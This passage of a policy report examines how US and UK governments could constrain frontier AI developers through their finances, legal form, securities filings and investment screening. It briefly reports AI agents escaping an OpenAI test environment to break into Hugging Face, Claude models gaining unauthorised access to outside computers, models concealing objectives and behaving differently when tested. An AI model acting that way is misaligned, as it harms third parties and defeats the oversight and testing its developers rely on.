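on the higher forecast, and nearly three years on the lower one.

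The other two cases depend on revenue. OpenAI planned on $13 billion for 2025 and aimed for $100 billion by 2027. The calculations here use $40 billion a year, a purely illustrative value between the two. If revenue halved and costs stayed the same, the higher burn would rise to $76 billion a year and the runway would fall to 1.3 years. With no revenue, OpenAI would last about a year.

All these numbers are rough, but OpenAI is probably the American developer that a loss of investors would hurt soonest.

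### Would a company short of money cut training or serving?

Developers use computing to train new models and to serve customers, which means running finished models to answer their requests. A company short of money can cut one and keep the other. Tom's Hardware estimated the split for Anthropic from its accounts for the first half of 2026:

| Use of computing | Cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
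| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion | 27% |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.64 billion | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $5.93 billion | 66% |

The split is approximate because Anthropic runs its chips as a single pool and does not disclose how it divides the cost. A year earlier, serving had taken up to 44%.

If Anthropic ran short of money, it would probably cut training first. Training brings in nothing until a new model is on sale. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion in computing and brought in $16.29 billion, almost seven times as much, so cutting that service would lose the company far more revenue than it saved.

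However, cutting training would save less cash than the split suggests. At third-quarter levels, Anthropic needs about $13 billion of computing a year to serve its customers and free users, but it owes about $70 billion in the coming year, and would probably owe most of that even if it trained nothing. It would gain mainly by using its training chips to serve customers. Customers seem to want that capacity, since Anthropic's filing says "customer demand exceeds available compute", as quoted in The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026).

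Anthropic's S-1 also suggests that the company would keep training for as long as it could. thezvi reads the filing as making AI that improves AI the core of the business plan, and as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic also warns in the filing that customers may switch to cheaper or open-source models. A developer that stopped training might report excellent finances for a year and then lose its customers to a better model. So it might cut free access, marketing and smaller experiments before it gave up its next large training run.

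When Anthropic ran short of computing in the third quarter, it paid extra for $5 billion of short-term capacity, which suggests that it did not want to take chips away from research. But it had more than $130 billion at the time and could afford to avoid that choice, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what a company short of cash would do. The case that training would be cut first therefore rests on the difference in what each use of computing earns, and it is strongest for a company within months of running out of cash.

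A shortage of money would then delay new models but leave existing ones in use. A government ban on sales that still allowed training could do the reverse. Anthropic would lose its revenue, but for the two years or so that its cash lasted, it could train models on the chips that had served customers.

### How the prospect of a ban lowers a company's value

A government may not need to ban anything to make investors pay less. A share is worth what its owner expects to receive from it in future, and a ban would end those payments. Suppose a company will produce cash flow C next year, and investors expect that flow to grow at a yearly rate g. They discount future money at a yearly rate r, the return they demand for waiting and for ordinary business risk. Each year there is also a chance h that the state shuts the company down and the shares become worthless. The company's value V is then

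V = C ÷ (r + h − g).

The chance of a shutdown works like an addition to the discount rate. Money due in ten years is worth less today because investors must wait for it, and even less because the company may no longer exist to pay it.

Take a company with C = $10 billion, r = 12% and g = 4%. With no risk of a ban, its value is

10 ÷ (0.12 − 0.04) = $125 billion.

If investors come to see a 4% chance of a ban each year, it falls to

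10 ÷ (0.12 + 0.04 − 0.04) = $83 billion,

which is a third less. A yearly chance of 4% may sound small, but it adds up to about one in three over ten years.

The formula makes the strong assumption that growth, the discount rate and the chance of a ban stay constant forever. It also requires r + h to be larger than g, because otherwise the value becomes infinite. It assumes that investors believe the threat and would recover nothing if it came true. If they expected to recover half their money, the effect would be roughly that of a 2% chance of total loss. The formula also treats cash as arriving continuously. With one payment at the end of each year, the same numbers give a fall of about 37%.

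High expected growth can outweigh the threat's effect on a company's value. If investors raised their growth forecast from 4% to 8%, the company would be worth $125 billion again. That four-point increase is a small revision for a developer. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about twelve times that of a year earlier, which is growth far beyond what the formula can handle.

A fast-growing company has to be valued in two stages. Suppose the same company's cash flow doubles each year until it reaches $80 billion in the fourth year, then grows at 4% a year. Leaving out the cash from the first three years, the company is worth about $710 billion today if there is no threat of a ban, and about $420 billion if there is a 4% chance of one each year. Even the lower figure is more than three times the value of the slow-growing company under no threat. An investor who believes in the growth will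 still buy, and may hardly notice the threat because it is so uncertain how many times the cash flow will double.

News about the business alone can move a valuation this much. Before Anthropic's listing, estimates of its value fell from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion after the company showed investors financial details, The Standard reports. With the same r and g as above, a yearly ban risk of about 2.7% would cause the same fall.

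A lower valuation makes it more expensive for a company to raise money, but not impossible. To raise $50 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the company has to sell about 3.3% of itself. If the threat of a ban cut that valuation by a third, it would have to sell 5%. Its existing shareholders would dislike that, but the company could still pay for its next training run.

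## What hold does a company's legal form give the state?

The threat of a ban makes shareholders poorer, but directors decide whether a company keeps training models. A state has another way to reach those directors, because a company exists only under a state's law. In the United States, founders create a company by filing a charter with one of the fifty states. The charter gives the company's purpose and share classes. The state then treats the company as a legal person that can own property and sign contracts. It also grants shareholders limited liability, so they can lose what they paid for their shares but owe nothing more, however much harm the company does.

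OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, although their headquarters are in San Francisco. Delaware law puts a board of directors in charge of a company. Directors must make informed decisions and be loyal to the company, and shareholders can sue them if they fail. State officials have fewer ways to intervene. Delaware's attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can ask a court to revoke the charter of a company that abuses its powers, but that is a last resort, and training a powerful model is not in itself an abuse. Any state's attorney general can also sue a company that deceives consumers in that state. Incorporation therefore gives officials a legal entity to sue but little say over what an ordinary company builds.

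### What a public benefit corporation owes the public

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its directors must also weigh the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

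The law leaves the balancing to the board. *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, an article in The Conversation by a scholar of nonprofit accountability, points out that the board also chooses which benefits and harms to report. Under Delaware law, a balancing decision stands if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and reached a result that a person of sound judgment could approve. A board that continued a risky training run could argue that humanity is safer with a careful developer at the frontier, and a judge would probably accept that argument.

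Members of the public can't sue to enforce the balance. Delaware allows such suits only by shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company. If the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, that is about 24,100 shares. OpenAI is still private, and 2% of its latest valuation is about $25 billion, so only its foundation and a few giant investors could sue on their own. Most of those investors would lose money if OpenAI became more cautious. A forum post, *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, claims that no Delaware public benefit corporation has ever faced liability for neglecting its public mission.

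The legal form does more to protect cautious directors than to punish reckless ones. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic warns investors it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its purpose, even if that reduces near-term shareholder value. Directors who agreed to a government's request to slow down would therefore have a good answer to angry shareholders, but they would first have to want to slow down.

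### How OpenAI's board lost to its staff and investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. It created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 because it needed more money for computing than donors would give. Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024, in return for a share of future profits. The Conversation reports that this share was capped at 100 times Microsoft's initial investment. Microsoft received no seat on the nonprofit's board, which kept legal control of the whole organisation.

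On 17 November 2023 the board used that control to dismiss Sam Altman. Neither the staff nor the investors had a vote. But most of the employees threatened to quit unless Altman returned, according to CalMatters' *California is investigating OpenAI’s conversion to a for-profit company* (2025). Microsoft offered to hire him and any colleagues who followed. The board could have been left controlling a company with few researchers that relied on Microsoft for its computing. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

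OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it had no power over where the staff worked next. A government order would be harder to escape by changing employers, because a law that binds OpenAI can bind Microsoft too. But officials who hoped to restrain a developer through its board would depend on directors whom staff and investors can abandon.

### Why two attorneys general had a say

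Altman's dismissal and return set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Investors also wanted ordinary shares with no cap on profits. In late 2024 they provided $6.6 billion that would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more traditional for-profit business. That December OpenAI proposed a typical public benefit corporation and an entirely separate nonprofit. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the plan, notes that the nonprofit's work would have had no explicit connection to AI safety.

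An ordinary company could have settled a recapitalization like OpenAI's with its shareholders. A charity has no shareholders to object if its managers sell its assets too cheaply, so American states give that job to the attorney general. Attorney General Kathy Jennings explains in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) that she represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means everyone, because its mission is to benefit "all of humanity". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in his state even when the charity is incorporated elsewhere. In December 2024 his office reminded OpenAI that its founding documents had "irrevocably dedicated" its assets to a charitable purpose, and asked what they were worth and how OpenAI meant to transfer them.

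Jennings had opened her review in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal. In 2025 OpenAI gave up the separation and agreed that the nonprofit would keep control of the new corporation. Jennings's office attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by both attorneys general. But Elon Musk had also sued to block the conversion, and Meta had urged Bonta to stop it, so it's hard to tell how much the officials achieved by themselves.

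In October 2025 Jennings issued a statement of no objection, and Bonta told Fortune (2025) that he would not oppose the plan in court. California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement that both sides signed, contains most of what OpenAI conceded in return:

| What OpenAI agreed to | Who can act on it |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit appoints and can remove the corporation's directors | The nonprofit's board |
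| Directors consider only the mission, and never shareholders' returns, on safety and security | The directors, with the attorneys general watching |
| A safety committee of the nonprofit can demand safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | The committee |
| 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker rights for itself or a headquarters outside California | California's attorney general, who can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense |
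| Senior managers meet the attorney general's office every quarter | California's attorney general |
| A public report on progress towards the mission, at least once a year | Anyone |

A committee of OpenAI's nonprofit has the power to halt a release, and the state has no vote on that committee. Under its agreement with OpenAI, California gained notice, information and the right to take disputes to a court in San Francisco. The state also has some security, because the agreement ends only with both sides' written consent, and Attorney General Bonta's promise not to object holds only if OpenAI gave him complete and accurate information.

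Critics doubted that OpenAI's nonprofit would ever use its powers. One, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called its control "illusory" because it had never been seen to impose its values on the business. Later testimony in Musk's lawsuit counts against this. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. The coalition Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes his testimony in its review of OpenAI's compliance, but still regards the restructuring as a major loss for the public.

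### Did the need for capital give the officials their power?

The attorneys general could have gone to court to protect the charity's assets whether or not OpenAI needed money, but its need for money made delay expensive. During the reviews, investors could not be sure of getting uncapped shares, and $6.6 billion of investment might have turned into debt. If OpenAI had been able to live on its own revenue, it could have withdrawn the plan and kept its old structure, leaving the officials with nothing to approve. SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment two months after the agreement, which fits the view that OpenAI accepted safety terms to secure capital.

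But a developer's need for capital gives state officials no such power if the developer was never a charity. Anthropic, for example, raised money privately in May 2026 without asking either attorney general for permission. The attorneys general had bargaining power over OpenAI because it was subject to charity law and also needed capital, and no other American frontier developer met both conditions.

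Investors also limited what the officials could ask for. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (WTOP News, 2026) reports that OpenAI was negotiating with investors and regulators at the same time over how far the nonprofit would stay in charge. Demanding too much might have driven away the money behind a large Californian employer, and the agreement itself opens with several paragraphs on jobs and tax revenue. The two offices obtained rules about who decides, but no limit on how large a model OpenAI may train or how fast.

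The officials lost much of this bargaining power once they approved the deal, but OpenAI's planned stock-market listing may restore some of it. A coalition that includes critics of the deal has asked Bonta to value the nonprofit's assets independently and check OpenAI's compliance before the listing, according to Economic Security Project. The agreement entitles him to notice if a listing would change who controls the company or weaken the nonprofit's rights, but it gives him no veto over the listing.

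### What the officials did after the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. Not For Private Gain describes the decisions that preceded the attack. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff connected suspicious activity to the test but advised that the test could continue. After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber tests three days later. The 2025 agreement allows directors to consider only the mission in safety decisions, but it is not publicly known whether anyone told the directors or the safety committee about these decisions. The committee consists of part-time board members, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has dedicated staff.

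The power to halt releases might not have helped, since the agents did their damage before anyone released the model. The committee also oversees model development, but it can do this only if somebody tells it what is happening.

OpenAI has met at least one other condition. The agreement required a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano took that seat on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, reports that nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on both boards.

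Bonta opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena (a legal demand for information) at the end of the month and sued on 16 November. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. One is that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law, partly by misleading people about the safety of its testing. The other is that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance (a harm to the community at large). Neither claim, as described there, relies on the 2025 agreement. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seems to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on either claim.

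The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI has reported losing control of agents at least 80 times in testing. If the court counted each of those as one violation by the foundation and one by the corporation, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently and reach a far larger sum. The state is also asking for an injunction and for any profits from the alleged misconduct. An order to change how OpenAI tests models would matter much more than the fines.

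The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. If that is true, a year of quarterly meetings had not given California a clear view of OpenAI's testing. Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Delaware has also turned to a subpoena.

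States with no part in the restructuring have done much the same. Alabama opened an investigation under its consumer protection law in August. It had already joined other states in demanding that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that led to the attack until the company could show it was in control, according to Reuters' *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026). So far, the special agreement has added little that is publicly visible to the powers every state already has. The attorneys general seem to want stronger powers. In September, Bonta and colleagues from both parties asked Congress to regulate large AI models immediately, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

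Bonta sued OpenAI even though California also had a financial reason to hesitate. Venture capital for AI, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

### Who controls Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic has no charitable assets for an attorney general to protect, and its new shareholders have little power over it. Its five classes of shares separate ownership from control:

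| Class | Holder | Vote | Share in the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One vote per share, 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a company called Founder LLC | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
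| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |

The trust's members have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the company wants them to have expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself, but it elects four of the seven directors, and the board can replace the chief executive. Shareholders elect the other three directors. The founders decide by majority vote among themselves how to cast their 50.1% of the shareholder vote, so they could block a slowdown even if every other shareholder voted for it.

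Shareholders have few other ways to force a change. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the structure could hinder an unwanted merger or an attempt to remove directors, and that the founders keep all their voting power if they sell shares. Once most of the founders have gone and their special share has lapsed, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which also slows any takeover of the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that the trust's majority exempts Anthropic from some Nasdaq stock exchange rules. This allows Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister, to sit on the committee that nominates directors.

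Pressure on shareholders therefore affects Anthropic's managers mainly through the share price. A lower price makes new capital more expensive and reduces the value of employees' shares, so some employees may leave. The founders would also lose money. The Class A shares listed for each of them were worth about $20 billion at the offering price, so a fall of a third would cost each founder nearly $7 billion on paper. But they have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so they have less personal incentive to protect the share price. The Tech Portal reports that most existing holders also agreed not to sell for up to 180 days after the listing, and the founders for up to a year, with some exceptions.

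Shareholders can do little when a founder controls the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. For years Meta resisted shareholders who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety.

Anthropic's trust faces the problem that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. The trust's directors could lawfully dismiss the chief executive to stop a dangerous project, but much of the staff could then walk out. The founders would also keep their 50.1% of general votes and might use them against the trust. A government that persuaded the trustees to slow Anthropic down would still have to win over at least some of the staff.

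### What securities law lets a regulator do

To sell shares to the public, a company files an S-1 with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describing its business, finances, ownership, managers' pay and main risks. SEC staff review the filing and send questions, and the company amends it until the staff are satisfied. The sale can go ahead only once the filing takes effect. By law that happens 20 days after the company submits it, but companies normally waive the deadline and wait for the staff to finish. If the filing is misleading or incomplete, the SEC can refuse to let it take effect or issue a stop order that suspends the offering.

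The SEC checks whether investors have the facts they need. It has no mandate to decide whether a product is too dangerous to build. Anthropic could therefore warn that advanced AI poses "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and still sell shares. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic's 335-page filing has 93 pages of risk factors, compared with 38 in SpaceX's. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlights Anthropic's warning that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, which may make their safety harder to measure. Anthropic also doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic accident.

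Such warnings protect the company because investors who lose money can't easily claim they weren't told of the risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, who studies stock-market listings, as saying that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Investors still rushed to buy Anthropic's shares, so disclosure did little to restrain the company.

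If the SEC wanted to slow AI development, it could ask more questions and drag out its review of a developer's filing. But it would probably lose in court if it refused a complete and honest filing because it feared the technology. A developer can also avoid the review by selling shares privately, as OpenAI has done so far.

Once listed, a company must publish audited accounts every year and unaudited ones every quarter, and promptly report major events such as a change of chief executive. Investors who bought shares in the offering can sue if the S-1 was materially false, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The company's reports give officials regular information about its spending and contracts. But the rules cover what matters to investors, so the company might never have to publish an alarming test result that it did not expect to affect its business.

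### A proposal to audit safety controls

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (The Korea Times), written shortly before the November listing, that securities law should cover more of what happens inside the companies. Her model is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The act requires managers to assess each year whether their internal controls, such as rules on who may approve a payment, would catch serious errors in the accounts. At many companies an outside auditor must also give an opinion. If either finds a material weakness, meaning a gap that could let a serious error through, the company has to disclose it.

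Zhang would apply similar rules to the most important AI safety controls, with continuous oversight, regular independent audits and attention from regulators to any material weakness. Her main example is four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during security tests. Investigators blamed badly configured test environments and miscommunication between Anthropic and its testing partner. Auditors know how to look for organisational failures of this kind. They could check, for instance, whether someone had confirmed that a test environment was sealed before the test began.

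She expects investors to become a powerful constituency for safety, because accidents, lawsuits and investigations can destroy the value of their shares and pensions. She also reports that industry groups insist unencumbered development is vital to the economy and national security, and that the Trump administration argues mandatory safety tests would make the United States lose its race with China. Ordinary voters have not united behind regulation either. In September the heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that promises "robust internal controls", but the accord is voluntary (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

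Auditing safety controls would also be difficult in practice, because nobody has agreed on standards for a safe model equivalent to the detailed ones accountants use to judge a set of accounts. Zhang herself notes that Claude may change its behaviour when it detects a test, so an auditor could approve controls that fail in ordinary use. Qualified auditors are also scarce. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each plan to put $1 billion into expanding independent assessment over five years, but assessors who depend on a developer's money may be reluctant to fail it. And if the rules covered only listed companies, OpenAI could avoid them by staying private.

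Zhang's argument also relies on shareholders holding managers accountable, which Anthropic's shareholders can't do by voting. Even if they could, limited liability would give them less reason for caution than the public has. If an accident did $5 trillion of damage, investors in a company worth $1.1 trillion, as Anthropic was at its offering price, could lose at most $1.1 trillion, and other people would bear the rest.

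## Which laws let a government block or redirect investment?

Company law and securities law give American officials almost no say over who may invest in an AI developer. Other laws give them some, but each of those laws protects something specific, such as national security or competition. To block an investment, an official has to show that it threatens what the law protects. Officials have much more power over foreign investors than over American ones.

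### Screening foreign investors

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that the Treasury chairs, reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. It can examine any deal that could give a foreign investor control of an American business. Since Congress widened its powers in 2018, it can also examine smaller stakes in companies that make critical technology, run critical infrastructure or hold sensitive personal data. It can examine these smaller stakes only if the investor gets a board seat, access to non-public technical information or a say in important decisions.

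The committee has 45 days for a review and usually another 45 for an investigation, and it can attach conditions to a deal. After an investigation, the president has 15 days to decide whether to block the deal, or to undo it if it has already closed. The president must find credible evidence that the foreign investor might do something that threatens national security. Courts can't review that finding. But in 2014 a federal appeals court ruled in favour of Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that President Obama had ordered to sell wind farms near a navy site in Oregon. The court held that an investor must see the unclassified evidence and have a chance to answer it.

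Japan's SoftBank and Abu Dhabi's MGX have invested in OpenAI, and Saudi Arabia's Humain has invested in xAI. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States keeps its cases confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it reviewed these investments or attached conditions to them. It can't review an investment that gives a fund only a small stake, with no board seat and no technical access.

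In 2023 Bloomberg reported that the committee had made a fund backed by the Saudi oil company Aramco sell its stake in Rain AI, a chip start-up in which Sam Altman had invested. The US Department of the Treasury's *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) has since invited comments on streamlining the review process.

Screening of foreign investment would matter more if American investors had already left, because the president could block investment from any foreign state that offered to replace them but wanted influence in return. British ministers have a broader power, because the National Security and Investment Act 2021 covers buyers of any nationality, including British ones. Buyers of large stakes in certain sectors, including AI, must notify the government first. Ministers can block a deal only if it poses a risk to national security.

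### Competition law

American law forbids a company from buying shares in another if the purchase may substantially lessen competition. The buyer of a large voting stake must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department and then wait, usually for 30 days. Officials can demand more information, which often adds months, but they have to persuade a judge to stop the deal.

The duty to notify applies to voting shares. Suppliers have made much of their investment in Anthropic through convertible notes and non-voting shares, which normally require no filing unless they convert into voting shares. Officials can still challenge such an investment, but they may learn of it later than if a filing were required.

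In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. A year later, its staff reported in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* that the cloud companies had gained consultation rights, some control and some exclusivity, and that the developers had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could make it expensive for a developer to change supplier and could leave other developers short of chips and engineers. They did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

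Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked whether the same kind of partnership counted as a merger. A minority stake can count if it gives the investor "material influence" over the other company's policy, provided that the company also has enough British turnover or the two together have a large enough share of a British market. The authority examined three partnerships with the leading developers:

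| Partnership | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | No power to investigate, September 2024 | Anthropic's British turnover and the companies' market share were too small |
| Google and Anthropic | No power to investigate, November 2024 | Google had no material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | No power to investigate, March 2025 | Microsoft had had material influence since 2019 but had not gone on to gain control |

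The Microsoft decision took almost fifteen months. The authority did find that it could investigate Microsoft's hiring of most staff at Inflection, a smaller developer, but cleared that deal in September 2024.

American officials came closest to forcing an investor out of a frontier developer in their antitrust case against Google. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The Justice Department then proposed making Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, which told the court that a forced sale would harm it. In March 2025 the department dropped that demand and instead asked for advance notice of Google's future AI investments. Mehta's September 2025 ruling on remedies let Google keep its stake in Anthropic, and Google has since promised Anthropic far more money.

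Even a successful competition case would be an odd way to slow AI, because competition officials want more developers with more ways to obtain chips. Competition law can also hinder a voluntary slowdown, because a court might treat an agreement among developers to delay their next models as an illegal cartel.

### Emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president act much more quickly. After declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from outside the United States, the president can issue an order that takes effect the same day. The order can freeze property in which a foreign country or person has an interest, or forbid dealings in it. The president can renew the emergency every year.

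A president could plausibly use the act to forbid MGX to invest in OpenAI. Using it against an American venture fund would be much harder, although some of these funds manage foreign money. Freezing OpenAI itself because foreigners own some of its shares would stretch the act further. The president would also have to explain how a threat posed by an American company's own research came from abroad.

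The act also exempts "informational materials" such as films, publications and artworks. In 2020, federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's attempt to ban the video app TikTok. A developer could argue that its models' answers are also informational materials, though no court seems to have settled the question.

If a president acted without a statute, judges would probably turn to the steel case of 1952. During the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power, even though he had said a stoppage would endanger the troops.

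### Limits on American money for Chinese AI

The American government already restricts investment to restrain the training of AI models, but only in China. In August 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14105, which used emergency powers to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, advanced chips and quantum technology. The rule that carries it out, the US Department of the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), explains that American investment matters even to companies that could find the money elsewhere, because American investors also bring prestige, management help, contacts with skilled staff and easier access to further funding.

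The rule took effect on 2 January 2025. It binds American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, American companies, and anyone in the United States. Chinese companies include those in Hong Kong and Macau, and companies elsewhere in which Chinese owners hold at least half. Pillsbury's *Prohibited and notifiable transactions* sets out the bans, which depend partly on the computing used to train a model. The rule also has a lower threshold, above which investors must report what they have done:

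| What the Chinese company develops | Treatment of an American investment |
|---|---|
| An AI system solely or intentionally for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Prohibited |
| An AI system trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Prohibited |
| An AI system trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, mainly on biological sequence data | Prohibited |
| Another AI system trained with more than 10²³ operations, or for certain uses such as controlling robots | Allowed, but the investor must report it |
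| Any other AI system | Allowed without a report |

The imaginary frontier model described earlier needed 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, twelve times the limit for a ban. But a strong model can fall below the limit. DeepSeek said that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens, and that the model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token. The same rule of thumb gives

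6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is a third of the limit. If DeepSeek had been selling shares then, and had no military or surveillance work, an American could have bought them and reported the purchase afterwards.

No official approves these investments in advance, so the investor has to find out what the company does and decide whether the rule forbids the deal. A report is due within 30 days of closing. According to Mondaq's *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under The Outbound Investment Security Program*, the maximum fine is $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. An investor who put $50 million into a prohibited company could therefore be fined up to $100 million, and the Treasury could also force a sale.

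Passive investors have more freedom. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) lists exceptions for publicly traded shares and for certain stakes of up to $2 million in investment funds. Americans can therefore generally buy the Hong Kong-listed shares of Z.ai and MiniMax, as long as they get no special rights. Their demand makes it cheaper for the two companies to sell new shares.

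Enforcement has been light so far. The Treasury received about 100 reports in the first 21 months. In 2025 officials reportedly questioned the venture capital firm Benchmark about Manus, a Chinese-founded developer of AI agents, after Benchmark led a $75 million funding round for the company, according to Torres Trade Law's *Outbound Enforcement Has Started; Treasury Contacting U.S. Investors* (2025). The first fine came in July 2026. Amidi, an American company, paid $200,000 for failing to notify the Treasury that a Chinese fund it controlled had invested $92,478 in a robotics developer. The investment itself appears to have been permissible, according to National Law Review's *Treasury Announces First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program*.

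### A statute, and a much wider ban

A president can revoke an executive order, but in December 2025 Congress gave the programme its own legal basis, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act). The act adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro to the countries covered, lets the Treasury add technologies, and authorises sanctions on some companies with Chinese ties. Its provisions last seven years. Congress allowed up to $150 million to run the programme, but the Treasury requested less than $10 million and seven new staff, according to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026).

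On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed rules under the act that would remove the compute thresholds and forbid American investment, with the usual exceptions, in any covered company that develops any AI system. Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) quotes the Treasury's reason, that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold" now distinguishes advanced models. Ball had raised much the same objection to compute thresholds. Stan's *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describing the aim as stopping adversaries "from using U.S. investment to develop critical technologies".

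The proposal covers far more than frontier developers. A Chinese company that built a product on someone else's model and extended what the model could do would count as a developer. A holding company that only supervised the work might count too. Holland & Knight expects the ban to cover most Chinese companies that sell a product with AI in it. The main exception is for companies that use a ready-made AI system internally and don't sell what they make with it.

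Dechert's *The Outbound Investment Net Widens* (2026) says the proposal would largely keep the exceptions for listed shares and small fund stakes. The old thresholds still applied in late November 2026. The public could comment on the proposal until 7 December, and the act requires final rules by 13 March 2027.

### Did the limits starve Chinese developers of money?

American and other foreign investors have largely withdrawn from Chinese start-ups, but most of the withdrawal came before the rule took effect. Deals with foreign investors made up 54.8% of Chinese venture capital deal value in 2018 and about 20% in 2023, according to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. Funds that raise money in dollars accounted for nearly 14% of Chinese venture fundraising in 2021 and barely 1% by early 2025.

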